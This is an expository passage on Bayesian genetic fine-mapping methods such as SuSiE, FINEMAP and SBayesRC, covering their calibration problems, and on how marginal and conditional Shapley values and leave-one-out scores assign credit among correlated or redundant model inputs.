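Wang ran other programs on the same data. CAVIAR, with its older definition, returned a single set of 108 variants, which contained the causal variants but did not separate the signals. DAP-G, a Bayesian program that groups variants into "signal clusters" by heuristic rules, returned a cluster for each real signal, but it also gave a probability of essentially 1 to a cluster around the top variant. That cluster shares no variant with either of SuSiE's final sets, so it cannot contain a causal variant. FINEMAP's ten most probable combinations all missed the causal variants at its default settings. They came closer when Wang doubled the assumed typical effect size, but that choice relied on the true effects, which an analyst of real data would not know.

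### Results on simulated and real data

Wang and colleagues tested SuSiE on 6,000 simulated data sets built on the real genotypes of 574 people. For each data set, they took 1,000 variants near one of 150 genes, chose between one and five as effect variables, and generated an artificial outcome in which those variables together explained 5%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the variation. Using real genotypes made the problem realistically hard because many variants were strongly correlated. The average variant had a correlation above 0.9 with 26 others and above 0.99 with eight.

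They measured coverage, the share of reported sets that contained an effect variable, and power, the share of effect variables that appeared in some set. They compared SuSiE with DAP-G and with hierarchical testing, which tests for significant groups of variables within a tree. They used 95% sets for SuSiE and DAP-G. Hierarchical testing has no equivalent setting, so they chose a significance level of 0.1, which gave it similar coverage.

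| Effect variables | SuSiE coverage | SuSiE power | SuSiE median size | DAP-G median size | Hierarchical testing median size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 6 | 7 | 34 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 6 | 8 | 37 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 7 | 9 | 54 |

With five effect variables, SuSiE found fewer than two of them on average. Part of the reason is that the simulations held the total variation explained constant, so individual effects tended to be weaker when there were more of them. When the total was 5%, a single effect variable had an expected z-score of about 5.5, while each of five equal effects explained 1% of the variation and had an expected z-score of about 2.4.

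The fall in coverage is more worrying, because users rely on the stated 95%. With five effect variables, one set in ten contained none of them, twice the 5% that the stated coverage implies. Wang and colleagues point out that a Bayesian credible set does not guarantee a particular coverage over repeated data. In a simulation with no effects, every reported set would be wrong. DAP-G had lower power than SuSiE throughout, and somewhat lower coverage for two or more effects, falling to 0.87 at five.

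Hierarchical testing first arranges the variables in a tree, with the most similar ones joined at the bottom. It tests whether the whole collection contains an effect, then tests smaller and smaller branches for as long as the results are significant, and reports the smallest significant groups. Wang and colleagues attribute the size of these groups partly to the tree. If the tree joins variables 2 and 3 at the bottom and adds variable 1 above them, the method cannot report {1, 2}. It has to report {1, 2, 3} even if the data show that the effect belongs to 1 or 2. This happens often with genetic variants because they do not form a natural tree. Some later methods avoid the problem by using linear programming to choose groups.

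With five effects, hierarchical testing had higher coverage than SuSiE (0.98 against 0.90), which may account for some of the difference in group size (54 against 7). But with one effect, hierarchical testing had lower coverage (0.94 against 0.98), and its groups were still more than twice as large.

For PIPs, the choice of program mattered much less. Wang and colleagues compared SuSiE with DAP-G, CAVIAR and FINEMAP, and at most 0.2% of PIPs differed by more than 0.1. But with three effect variables, SuSiE took an average of 0.64 seconds per data set and CAVIAR took 48 minutes. CAVIAR evaluates every possible combination of variants, and 1,000 variants have about 167 million combinations of up to three. The computation in each pass of SuSiE grows only in proportion to the number of people, the number of variants and L.

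SuSiE was also applied to real data on splicing, the process by which cells cut segments called introns out of RNA. The data covered 77,345 introns in cells from 87 people, with about 600 nearby variants for each intron. SuSiE returned 2,652 credible sets with a median size of 7, and 457 of them contained a single variant. Most introns with a credible set had only one, but SuSiE found 156 additional signals that a method limited to one signal per intron would have missed. The true causal variants are unknown, but the main and additional signals both tended to lie in regions of DNA that regulate genes, which is some independent evidence that they are real.

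### Where the algorithm fails

SuSiE updates one single effect at a time, and no update can make the fit worse, so it can get stuck in a poor solution. Wang and colleagues constructed an example from a different problem, finding where the average of a series of measurements jumps. Each possible position of a jump is a variable, and neighbouring positions are highly correlated. In the example, the average jumps and soon returns to its old level. Adding either jump alone makes the fit worse, so the algorithm, which starts with no jumps, adds neither and returns no credible sets. When they started it from the correct answer, it kept both jumps and reached a higher value of the quantity it maximises (−148.2 instead of −181.8), which shows that the model can represent both jumps even though the algorithm doesn't find them from its usual starting point.

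Such failures were rare in the genetic simulations. The software now has an optional refinement step that looks for better solutions after the first fit. This step takes extra time and is off by default.

SuSiE also relies on few variables having effects. Wang and colleagues report convergence problems in experiments where 200 of 1,000 variables had effects. *Benchmarking Sparse Variable Selection Methods for Genomic Data Analyses* (Kollipara, Maiti and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on simulated data with 200 observations and 1,000 variables. When 1% of the variables had effects and the signal was five times as large as the noise, SuSiE selected exactly the right ones. When the variables were correlated and 1% had effects, it scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But it found none of the effects in a scenario with ten effects of mixed size or in another with thirty mostly weak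 ones. Every method struggled in these two scenarios, where the best scores were 0.24 and about 0.27. Kollipara and colleagues selected variables by their individual PIPs, so their results do not test the credible sets.

### Summary data and other outcomes

The original algorithm needs the genotypes and outcome of every person in the study. *Fine-mapping from summary data with the “Sum of Single Effects” model* (Zou, Carbonetto and colleagues, 2022) showed that the algorithm uses only a few totals calculated from these data. If the variables are standardised, an analyst can calculate the totals from the z-scores, the sample size and the matrix of correlations between variants. If the correlations come from the study itself, the results are the same as with the individual data.

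Studies often do not publish their correlations, so analysts estimate them from a reference panel, a separate group of people with similar ancestry. This makes the results approximate, because the algorithm uses the correlations to work out how much of each variant's association the other single effects explain. Zou and colleagues show that even one variant can distort the results if its two versions are coded in opposite ways in the study and the panel. They provide diagnostic checks for such inconsistencies.

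*Bayesian variable selection in a Cox proportional hazards model* (Yang, Tayeb and colleagues, 2025) extends SuSiE to survival data, such as the age at which people develop a disease. The Cox model describes how each variable raises or lowers the rate at which the event occurs. The algorithm includes the current estimates of the other single effects in the regression as a fixed term, then estimates one effect in the usual way. It does this because it cannot simply subtract an effect from an age of onset, particularly for people who have not developed the disease by the end of the study. Yang and colleagues applied the method to asthma in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and identified 14 risk variants in eight regions. Six of the variants had a PIP above 0.5, and two of those six were already known to cause disease.

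*SuSiE 2.0* (McCreight, Cho and colleagues, 2025) describes a redesigned version of the software that runs up to five times faster on summary data. According to Stephens Lab's *News and Updates*, the 2026 release also includes SuSiE-inf, which allows for very many tiny background effects alongside the few larger ones.

Yang and colleagues note that the same approach would work with other kinds of regression, including logistic regression, which suits yes-or-no outcomes such as whether a borrower defaults.

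## When the stated probabilities are wrong

Fine-mapping calculates its probabilities from a statistical model, so they match actual frequencies only when the model's assumptions roughly hold. In the last section's simulations with five effect variables, for example, only 90% of SuSiE's 95% sets contained an effect variable.

Even when every assumption holds, the 95% is an average over effects of many sizes. In studies of disease, analysts usually assume that the logarithm of the causal variant's odds ratio follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. If effects follow this distribution, 95% sets contain the causal variant at least 95% of the time overall. But each causal variant has one fixed effect, and if researchers repeated the same study many times, their sets would contain the variant more than 95% of the time for some effect sizes and less often for others.

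Coverage is lower when the effect is very small. If the data don't indicate which variant is causal, the causal variant is no more likely to be in the set than any other. The analyst adds variants in order of PIP, highest first, until the total reaches 0.95, which usually takes fewer than 95% of the variants. The set therefore contains the causal variant less than 95% of the time. Coverage must be higher for larger effects to bring the average up to 95%.

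### Mapping only the strong signals

Researchers rarely fine-map a region unless it has a strong association. Hutchinson and colleagues studied how this selection affects coverage. In each simulation, they gave one variant an effect, ran a study and built a 90% credible set. They then repeated the study 5,000 times with the same causal variant and effect, and compared the share of repeats whose set contained the variant with the total PIP of the original set.

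When the smallest p-value in the region was between one in 10,000 and one in a trillion, coverage was usually higher than the total PIP. Many of the associations that researchers fine-map fall in this range, so the stated probabilities for their sets tend to be too low. When the smallest p-value was above one in 10,000, coverage was lower than the total PIP. Hutchinson and colleagues attribute the higher coverage to selection, because regions that pass a threshold tend to have larger effects than expected under the prior distribution.

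They correct for this by simulation, using the z-scores and correlations of the region itself:

1. Estimate the causal variant's expected z-score by averaging the absolute z-scores in the region, weighted by PIP. For the earlier example with variants A, B and C, this gives 0.83 × 6 + 0.17 × 5.7, or about 5.95.
2. Assume that one particular variant is causal and has this expected score. Simulate 1,000 sets of z-scores, build a credible set from each, and record how many contain the variant.
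3. Do the same for every other variant with a PIP above 0.001, and average the results, again weighted by PIP.

The average estimates the actual coverage. If it is above the target, the analyst can lower the cutoff for the total PIP until the two match. In a simulated region of 200 variants, a standard 90% set had eight variants and an actual coverage of 97%. Lowering the cutoff from 0.9 to 0.78 reduced the set to four variants, with an actual coverage of 91%.

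Hutchinson and colleagues then applied the correction to a study of type 1 diabetes with 6,670 patients and 12,262 controls. The correction shortened the 95% sets in 27 of 39 regions and did not lengthen any. The total number of candidate variants fell from 658 to 582, a modest but useful reduction.

One of the shortened sets shows what the corrected figure means. Near the gene *PTPN22*, the original set had two almost perfectly correlated variants, with PIPs of 0.86 and 0.14. The corrected set contained only the first, with an estimated coverage of 95%. But the correction does not change the PIPs. If the prior is right, the probability that this variant is causal is still 86%, because a PIP already takes account of the data that led researchers to select the region. The 95% describes how often the procedure would succeed over repeated studies, including those in which it would return both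 variants. A laboratory deciding whether to test the second variant needs the 86%. (The first variant does change a protein, which is separate evidence in its favour.)

### Many small effects

An overcautious set wastes some laboratory time, but an overconfident PIP is worse because it can send researchers to the wrong variant. In *Improving fine-mapping by modeling infinitesimal effects*, Cui, Elzur and colleagues (2024) looked for overconfidence in real data, where nobody knows the causal variants.

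The researchers used ten traits, including height and cholesterol, measured in about 366,000 people in UK Biobank. They first fine-mapped each trait in a random subsample of 100,000 people and noted every variant with a PIP above 0.9. The replication failure rate is the share of those variants whose PIP fell below 0.1 in the full sample.

The failure rate was 15% for SuSiE and 12% for FINEMAP, a program that searches for probable combinations of causal variants. The selected variants had an average PIP of about 0.98, so only about 2% of them should have been non-causal. When Cui and colleagues simulated data that met all the model's assumptions, the failure rate was close to the expected rate.

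If a variant is causal, and the full sample is large enough to detect it, its PIP should stay high. The failure rate is therefore a rough lower limit on the share of false discoveries. The true share may be higher because a false discovery can also keep its high PIP, particularly when the smaller sample is part of the larger one. But a few of the variants that failed may have been causal, and the larger analysis may have been wrong about them. As a group, the failed variants were less likely than the successful ones to lie in DNA that codes for proteins or regulates genes, but more likely to do so than variants in general.

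The check doesn't require knowing the true answer, so an analyst could also apply it to probabilities assigned to a neural network's inputs.

To find the cause, Cui and colleagues simulated traits using the real genotypes of about 150,000 people and broke the model's assumptions in several ways. Errors in inferred genotypes and an unusual distribution of the larger effects did little harm. The main problem was a large number of small effects. SuSiE and FINEMAP assume that only a few variants in a region have any effect. In one simulation, 1% of all variants had small effects that together accounted for three-quarters of the trait's heritability. Only about 80% of the variants with a PIP of at least 0.9 were causal, although their PIPs implied that 97% would be. Cui and colleagues counted variants with small effects as causal, so the other 20% had no effect.

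Small effects cause false discoveries because they can add up to a misleading peak at a variant with no effect, as the two causal variants did in the last section. Stephens Lab's *Fine-mapping with SuSiE-ash and SuSiE-inf* shows this in simulated data on 1,000 people and 5,000 variants, 23 of which have effects. SuSiE built a credible set around a variant with no effect, whose z-score of 3.89 was made up of small contributions from its correlations with several effect variants. Only one of the five sets SuSiE returned contained an effect variant. A stricter purity threshold of 0.8 removed some of the false sets but not all.

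### Adding a background to the model

Cui and colleagues changed the model to allow for the small effects. In SuSiE-inf, the outcome is

y = X(β + α) + e,

where β contains the few large effects, as in SuSiE, and α gives every variant a small effect from a normal distribution with variance τ². The program estimates τ² separately for each region.

We can see what this changes by working out how much the z-score of a variant with no large effect should vary. Under the original model, if there are no large effects nearby, its variance is 1. With the background effects it is about

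1 + nτ²ℓ,

where n is the number of people and ℓ is the sum of the variant's squared correlations with all the variants in the region, including itself. Suppose ten million variants share half of a trait's variation equally, which makes τ² 0.00000005, and that ℓ is 200. With 100,000 people, the standard deviation of the z-score is 1.4. With 366,000 people it is 2.2, so a z-score of 6 is much less remarkable than it would be under the original model. The problem therefore grows with the size of the study. A program that ignores the background has to explain the extra variation with additional large effects.

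The change also alters what a PIP means. In SuSiE, a PIP is the probability that a variant has any effect, but in SuSiE-inf, where every variant may have a small effect, it is the probability that a variant has a large effect in addition to any small one.

On the UK Biobank data, SuSiE-inf had a substantially lower replication failure rate than SuSiE, though the rate was still higher than in ideal simulations. It also returned 42% fewer credible sets. Variants with a high PIP only under SuSiE-inf were 58% more enriched for coding and regulatory DNA than variants with a high PIP only under SuSiE, which suggests that SuSiE-inf selected variants better and was not simply discarding real signals along with false ones.

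SuSiE-inf can still discard real signals. On Stephens Lab's simulated data, it returned only one set, which correctly contained the variant with the largest effect. Other variants had masked that effect so thoroughly that the variant's own z-score was −0.41. But SuSiE-inf lost the one real signal that SuSiE had found. A newer version, SuSiE-ash, uses a more flexible distribution for the background effects, so that some can be moderately large while most are close to zero. It returned three sets that each contained an effect variant, but the top-ranked variant in each set had no effect, and it missed the largest effect. The software's developers chose this single data set to demonstrate their methods, so it does not show which version is better in general.

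Confounding can also make PIPs wrong. If two ancestry groups differ in both diet and variant frequencies, a variant with no effect on a trait can appear to affect it when the trait depends on diet. When Cui and colleagues simulated such differences and used an association test that corrected for them poorly, SuSiE's PIPs were too high and SuSiE-inf's were even worse. *The impact of stability considerations on genetic fine-mapping* (Aw, Jin and colleagues, 2023) compared the usual statistical correction for ancestry with a search for variants that fine-mapping selects repeatedly in different ancestry groups. Neither approach found more causal variants in simulations, but the variants that both selected were more often causal than those that only one selected.

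### Fine-mapping the whole genome at once

A single region contains little information about how effect sizes are distributed, so programs that analyse one region at a time rely heavily on their default assumptions. In *Genome-wide fine-mapping improves identification of causal variants* (2026), Wu, Zheng and colleagues tested a method that estimates the distribution from the whole genome. Their program, SBayesRC, sorts effects into five classes, from zero to large, and estimates how common each class is. It also estimates which kinds of DNA tend to contain variants with effects. If protein-coding variants elsewhere in the genome often have effects, a coding variant starts with a higher prior probability than its non-coding neighbours.

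Wu and colleagues simulated traits in 100,000 people under three patterns of effects. SuSiE and FINEMAP gave high PIPs to too many non-causal variants in all three. SuSiE-inf and the corresponding version of FINEMAP did reasonably well when the causal variants were scattered at random, but not in the third pattern, where they were concentrated among common variants with many correlated neighbours. SBayesRC's PIPs were close to the actual proportions of causal variants in all three patterns. It had an advantage over SuSiE-inf in the third because Wu and colleagues had given it information on variant frequency and local correlation, which determined where the causal variants were. A version of SuSiE with the same information still had too many false discoveries.

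Testing replication in separate groups of people is stricter than comparing a subsample with the full sample that contains it. In such a test, SBayesRC's replication rate for variants with a PIP above 0.9 in both groups was 8% higher than SuSiE-inf's and 31% higher than FINEMAP's.

Mapping the whole genome also removes the need to select regions with strong associations first. Across 48 traits, SBayesRC returned 19,863 sets at the 90% level, with a median of five variants, and about 30% of them lay outside the regions that a standard association study would have selected. In simulations, about 90% of the sets outside such regions contained a causal variant, so the stated probability was accurate for weaker signals too. But most effects are still too small to locate. The 19,863 sets captured only an estimated 0.9% of all causal variants, and the captured variants accounted for about 18% of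 the heritability due to common variants.

### When the algorithm settles on a poor answer

SuSiE calculates the probabilities for each single effect using its current estimates of the others. The 95% probability of a credible set therefore doesn't account for the chance that the algorithm has settled on a poor solution. In the change-point example from the last section, SuSiE missed two jumps that its model could represent, so changing the model's assumptions about effect sizes would not necessarily have helped.

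A different algorithm may not make the same error. Cui and colleagues recommend running both SuSiE-inf and their version of FINEMAP and giving each variant the lower of its two PIPs. SBayesRC draws thousands of random samples from the possible solutions instead of improving a single solution. Wu and colleagues ran this sampling four times in parallel and checked, for each variant, whether the PIP varied more between runs than within them. They advise caution about a high PIP when the runs disagree.

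Agreement between programs is weaker evidence when they share assumptions. SuSiE and FINEMAP search for solutions in different ways, but both assume that few variants have effects, and both had high replication failure rates.

### Cohorts that measured different variants

The largest genetic studies are meta-analyses, which combine results from many cohorts. The cohorts often use different genotyping chips, and they also often use different reference data to infer the variants the chips do not read. As a result, one variant may have data from every participant while its neighbour has data from only half.

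In the earlier example, variant A was causal and had an expected z-score of 6, while its neighbour B had 5.7. If half the participants come from cohorts without data on A, A's expected score falls to 6/√2, or 4.2, while B's stays at 5.7. A's Bayes factor drops from 3.4 million to about 670, its PIP falls from 0.83 to 0.001, and B's PIP rises to 0.999. The 95% set now contains only B, which has no effect.

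Kanai, Elzur and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-analysis fine-mapping is often miscalibrated at single-variant resolution*, tested the single-variant method on simulated meta-analyses of ten cohorts with 10,000 people each. In the most varied combinations of chips and reference data, up to 37% of the variants with a PIP above 0.9 were not causal, although the PIPs implied 2%. In about two-thirds of the regions with such a false discovery, the causal variant and the false one had different sample sizes.

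A meta-analysis of COVID-19 provides a real example. A variant in the immune gene *TYK2* is known to reduce the gene's function, and its squared correlation with the top-scoring variant in the region was 0.82. The *TYK2* variant was missing from two more cohorts than the top variant was, and its PIP was below 0.001. Nobody has shown that it is the causal variant for COVID-19, but an analyst who relied on the PIP would have dismissed a very plausible candidate.

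Kanai and colleagues developed a check called SLALOM, which looks for variants whose scores do not fit their correlations. If only one variant in a region is causal, a neighbour's z-score should be about r times the causal variant's. SLALOM uses the variant with the highest PIP in place of the unknown causal one and calculates, for every other variant i,

T = (zᵢ − r × z_top)² / (1 − r²).

A large T means that the two scores are inconsistent. SLALOM flags a region if any variant whose squared correlation with the top variant is above 0.6 has a T so large that chance would produce it less than once in 10,000 times. In the example with half of A's data missing, B is the top variant, and A should score about 5.4 but scores 4.2. T is about 14, which chance would produce roughly twice in 10,000 times, so SLALOM would narrowly fail to flag the region.

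Kanai and colleagues applied the check to meta-analyses of 14 diseases that combined up to 1.8 million people, and it flagged 67% of the 407 regions they tested. A flag does not prove that the PIPs are wrong, but flagged regions probably contain more errors. In a larger collection of published studies, the team looked at regions where a protein-changing variant was strongly correlated with the top-scoring one. Such variants are often causal, but they had the highest PIP in only 17% of the flagged regions, compared with 40% of the unflagged ones.

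Deleting every variant with incomplete data could remove the causal variant. *FINEMAP-miss* (Kartau and Pirinen, 2025) keeps these variants and changes the model instead. It calculates each variant's expected z-score from that variant's own sample size. It also accounts for the weaker correlation between the errors in two z-scores when the scores come from partly different people. If half of A's data is missing, the correlation between the errors for A and B falls from 0.95 to 0.67.

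In simulations where the causal variant had data from only one cohort, standard FINEMAP was severely overconfident. Estimating the missing results from neighbouring variants mostly corrected this with two cohorts and 200,000 people, but false discoveries returned with ten cohorts and a million people. This approach differed most from FINEMAP-miss when the causal variant's genotypes had been inferred from reference data with low certainty. The highest PIP of any non-causal variant then averaged 0.41 with the estimated results and 0.04 with FINEMAP-miss.

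Kartau and Pirinen also analysed the region near the gene *FGFR2* in a breast cancer meta-analysis of two cohorts. Two variants there are perfectly correlated in reference data, so their PIPs should be similar. But only one of them had data from both cohorts, so their PIPs were very different when FINEMAP used estimates for the missing results. FINEMAP-miss treated the variants highly correlated with the top one as plausible candidates too.

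The new program still needs accurate correlations between variants, and a meta-analysis often has to take these from a reference panel. Kartau and Pirinen cite a migraine study in which reference correlations gave accurate results in 24 of 26 regions and failed in the other two.

### A cause that nobody measured

FINEMAP-miss can only consider variants with data from at least one cohort. If the causal variant is missing from every cohort, the probability goes to the measured variants most strongly correlated with it. For example, *Fine-mapping* reports that in FinnGen, a large Finnish genetic study, the top variant in one of the two credible sets for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) had a PIP of 1.00. But that variant is unlikely to be causal, because it is strongly correlated with a known genetic cause of ALS in the gene *C9orf72*.

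That cause is a repeat expansion. Most people have a few copies of a six-letter DNA sequence in this gene, but some have hundreds or thousands. A standard genotyping chip reads single letters and does not count the copies. In *C9orf72 hexanucleotide repeat allele tagging SNPs*, Kaivola, Pirinen and colleagues (2023) counted the copies with a separate laboratory test in 683 Finnish ALS patients and 3,196 controls, then looked for the SNPs that best predicted the expansion.

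The SNP most strongly associated with ALS was rs139185008, probably the one in the FinnGen result. One version of it was associated with about 11 times the odds of ALS. The SNP was also the best marker of the expansion. Of the 179 patients with the expansion, 80% carried this version, compared with about 3% of controls.

When Kaivola and colleagues removed the patients with the expansion, 6% of the remaining patients carried the SNP, and the odds ratio fell to about 2. Most of the SNP's association with ALS was therefore due to the expansion. They suggest that the rest may also be an effect of the repeat, since repeats of intermediate length may contribute to the association and also tend to occur with the SNP. Their data do not rule out another cause nearby.

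Cui and colleagues found that removing some causal variants from their simulated data did little harm to calibration. But they averaged over many variants, and the probabilities in one region can still be seriously wrong when average calibration is good. This is most likely when the missing causal variant has a strong effect and one measured variant is a much better marker of it than the rest.

The replication failure rate would not reveal this error. In a larger sample from the same population, the SNP would still be the best available marker of the expansion, and its PIP would stay at 1.00.

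## How attribution methods divide credit among correlated inputs

In fine-mapping, nobody knows which variant has an effect, whereas a lender can find out what its model does by running it. But there is no obvious way to turn the results into one score per input. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) shows that many attribution methods differ in only three choices: which behaviour of the model to explain, how to remove inputs from it, and how to summarise the effects of removing them. It is hard to choose how to remove inputs when they are correlated, and how to summarise the effects when they are redundant.

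### The Shapley value

To define the Shapley value exactly, let v(S) be the amount that a group S of players earns alone, and let n be the number of players. Player i's share is

φᵢ = the sum, over every group S that excludes i, of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)].

The factor in front is the share of all possible orders of arrival in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. The formula therefore gives i's average contribution on arrival. With two players it reduces to

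φ₁ = ½[v(1) − v(none)] + ½[v(1, 2) − v(2)].

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, lists four requirements and says that only this formula meets all four. The shares add up to the total, a player who never contributes anything gets nothing, players who always contribute equally get equal shares, and when two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of that player's shares in the two games.

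To apply the formula to a model, an analyst treats the inputs as players and lets v(S) be the model's output when only the inputs in S are known. The model needs a value for every input, so the analyst fills in the missing ones. For marginal Shapley values, the analyst takes them from randomly chosen cases in the data, regardless of the known inputs, and averages the outputs. For conditional Shapley values, the analyst averages only over cases that match the known inputs. The four requirements hold for either version of v, so they don't help the analyst choose between the two versions.

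### Two correlated inputs in a linear model

Take the model f = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, where both inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and have correlation ρ. Among cases with a given value of x₁, the average of x₂ is ρx₁, which is all we need to calculate v.

| Known inputs | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | b₁x₁ | b₁x₁ + ρb₂x₁ |
| x₂ | b₂x₂ | b₂x₂ + ρb₁x₂ |
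| Both | b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ | b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ |

In the marginal version, x₁ adds b₁x₁ whether it arrives first or last, so

φ₁ = b₁x₁.

In the conditional version, x₁ adds b₁x₁ + ρb₂x₁ if it arrives first, because it also gives information about x₂. If it arrives last, it adds only b₁x₁ − ρb₁x₂, because x₂ has already given away part of its value. The average is

φ₁ = b₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(b₂x₁ − b₁x₂).

Now suppose the model uses only the first input, so f = x₁, and that x₁ = x₂ = 1 and ρ = 0.9. The output is 1, and the marginal values are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The conditional values are 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 for x₁ and 0.45 for x₂, so almost half the credit goes to an input the model does not use. Body mass index received credit in the mortality model for the same reason.

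*Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026) proves more general versions of this result (SHAP is the most popular software for Shapley values). If m inputs carry the same information and the model uses only one, each gets 1/m of the credit, so with ten such inputs, the one the model uses gets 0.1. Ten identical variants that include one causal variant also have PIPs of 0.1 each, but those PIPs measure uncertainty about which variant has the effect. There is no such uncertainty about which input the model uses, because the formula f = x₁ shows it.

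Mohseni and colleagues also show that the credit for an unused input can change sign when the population changes. If the correlation in our example were −0.9, x₂ would get −0.45 and x₁ would get 1.45 for the same model and applicant.

### Faithful to the function or to the data

The main argument for marginal values is that they describe the function the lender runs, so an input that does not appear in the function gets zero. Rozenfeld, of the bank Capital One, gives the causal justification that filling in the other inputs without regard to x₁ reproduces what happens when someone types a new value of x₁ into the model. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that this is an intervention on the numbers in the computer. It does not show what would happen if the applicant's real income changed.

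Rozenfeld also shows that, with two inputs, conditional values are the average of the values from two causal assumptions. In our example, if x₁ caused x₂, a causal version of the Shapley value would give 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. If x₂ caused x₁, it would give 0.1 to x₁ and 0.9 to x₂. The average is 0.55 for x₁ and 0.45 for x₂. Rozenfeld concludes that using conditional values confuses correlation with causation and that analysts should not use them when inputs are correlated.

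This is a good reason not to read conditional values as causal effects, but they are still informative. Among people with x₂ = 1, the model's average output is 0.9 higher than in the whole population, and sometimes an analyst wants to know this. Suppose a lender's model uses postcode but not ethnicity, and the two are correlated. The marginal value for ethnicity is zero, but the conditional value may be nonzero, which could alert an auditor that the model treats ethnic groups differently.

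The main objection to marginal values is that they depend on the model's output for unrealistic cases. In our example, people with x₁ = 1 have an average x₂ of 0.9, with a standard deviation of about 0.44. When the marginal method fills in x₂ at random, about 55% of the values it fills in are more than two standard deviations from that average, compared with about 5% for real people. With Nair and colleagues' two counts of credit inquiries, random filling can produce impossible combinations, such as five inquiries in the past year but only two in the past two years.

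For a linear model this is harmless, because the formula is the same everywhere. A neural network or a tree ensemble can give arbitrary outputs for combinations absent from its training data. Two networks could give the same output for every real applicant and still have different marginal values, only because their outputs differ for applicants who cannot exist. Mohseni and colleagues describe an extreme case in malware detection. The inputs are statistics about a program file, such as byte frequencies and section headers, which all depend on how the file was built. Marginal filling combines the headers of one file with the byte frequencies of another, producing a combination that no working program would have.

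Conditional values avoid such cases but are hard to calculate. Chen, Covert and colleagues give the example of a person who is 5.879 feet tall. If nobody else in the data has exactly this height, there are no matching cases to average. Analysts can accept approximate matches, assume a normal distribution, or train a second model to estimate the averages. Errors in these estimates become errors in the attribution, and on real data analysts can rarely check how accurate the estimates are.

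Practitioners currently favour marginal values. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), they are the default in recent releases of TreeSHAP, the standard program for tree ensembles. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a variant that fills in each missing input independently of the others. That variant also produces the most unrealistic cases, so the rating is not evidence that it is accurate.

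Marginal values are better for showing what this fitted model uses, provided that the analyst states which population supplied the filled-in values. Conditional values give a hint of what other equally accurate models would use. If another lender's model were f = x₂, the marginal values in our example would switch from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1, while the conditional values would only change from 0.55 and 0.45 to 0.45 and 0.55. Conditional values therefore depend less on which of two similar inputs a model uses, although they don't show that a model using the other input would be equally accurate. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such inputs can be complete, faithful to each model and stable across models. Neither marginal nor conditional values show what causes defaults. Causal versions of the Shapley value exist, but the analyst has to supply the causal relationships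 between the inputs.

### When either input is enough

Redundancy causes a different problem. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a low income or a high debt ratio, and an applicant has both. The output is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. The simplest attribution method, leave-one-out, removes one input at a time, here by replacing it with an acceptable value, and records the change in the output. Either input alone is enough for a refusal, so both get 0, as with the penalty that Shanklin and colleagues describe.

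If the lender refused only applicants with both problems, removing either would reverse the decision, so each input would get 1. The Shapley value gives ½ to each input under both rules.

| Rule | v(none) | v(income) | v(ratio) | v(both) | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income or ratio | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| Income and ratio | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |

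The first input added gets all the credit under the "or" rule, and the last one added gets it all under the "and" rule. Each of the two inputs is first in half the orders and last in the other half, so its average credit is the same under both rules.

Leave-one-out therefore distinguishes between the rules, but under the "or" rule its scores make it look as if neither input mattered. The same thing happens with the AI agents in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), where every agent has a clone that can do the same work, so removing one agent has no effect and leave-one-out gives it no credit. Shapley values divide the credit equally between clones, but they do not show that either could have done the work alone. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) makes this point using the "or" game with two identical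 models. Each gets half the credit, even though the ecosystem would lose nothing if only one of them were removed.

*The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with unequal scores. A simple model rates a review at 0.7 if it contains "nice", or at 0.6 if it contains "good" but not "nice". For a review that contains both words, the Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good". "Nice" alone would have been enough for the rating of 0.7, but a reader could easily conclude from these values that both words were needed.

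Inputs can be correlated without being redundant, and the reverse is also true. For example, if the model is f = x₁ and x₂ always equals x₁, the inputs are perfectly correlated but not redundant, because changing x₁ alone changes the output.

Conditional removal hides this distinction. If x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ and both equal 1, knowing either one determines the output of f = x₁. The conditional values of v are then 0, 1, 1 and 1, exactly as in the "or" row of the table. No summary of these four numbers, including Shapley values and leave-one-out scores, can show whether the model accepts either input or uses only the first. To find out, an analyst has to change one input without changing the other.

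Experiments confirm that inputs with the same information need not be redundant for an AI model. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) tested ten vision-language models, which take text and images as input. They gave each model a problem as text and as a picture containing the same information, then gave it each version alone. Either version alone reproduced the model's original answer in only 54.6% of cases on problems about the maximum flow through a network, and in 80.9% on problems about whether a function is odd or even.

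The models' own accounts of which inputs they needed were less reliable than tests that ran the models on each input alone. In these accounts, either version would have been enough in 88.3% of the flow problems and 92.6% of the function problems. When the task was to identify a film's genres from a plot summary and a poster, neither input alone produced the same answer as both together in 38% of cases, but this could be inferred from the models' accounts in only 14.3%. Javadov and colleagues used different prompts for the accounts and the tests, which may explain part of these gaps.

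### Two meanings of "or"

"Income or the debt ratio caused the refusal" can mean that either one was enough, or that only one of them mattered and we do not know which. In the second case, further evidence may remove our uncertainty. In the first, it is a fact about the model that either one was enough, so further tests will only confirm it.

If either problem is enough for a refusal, the applicant has to fix both. If only one counts, the applicant just has to find out which one and fix it.

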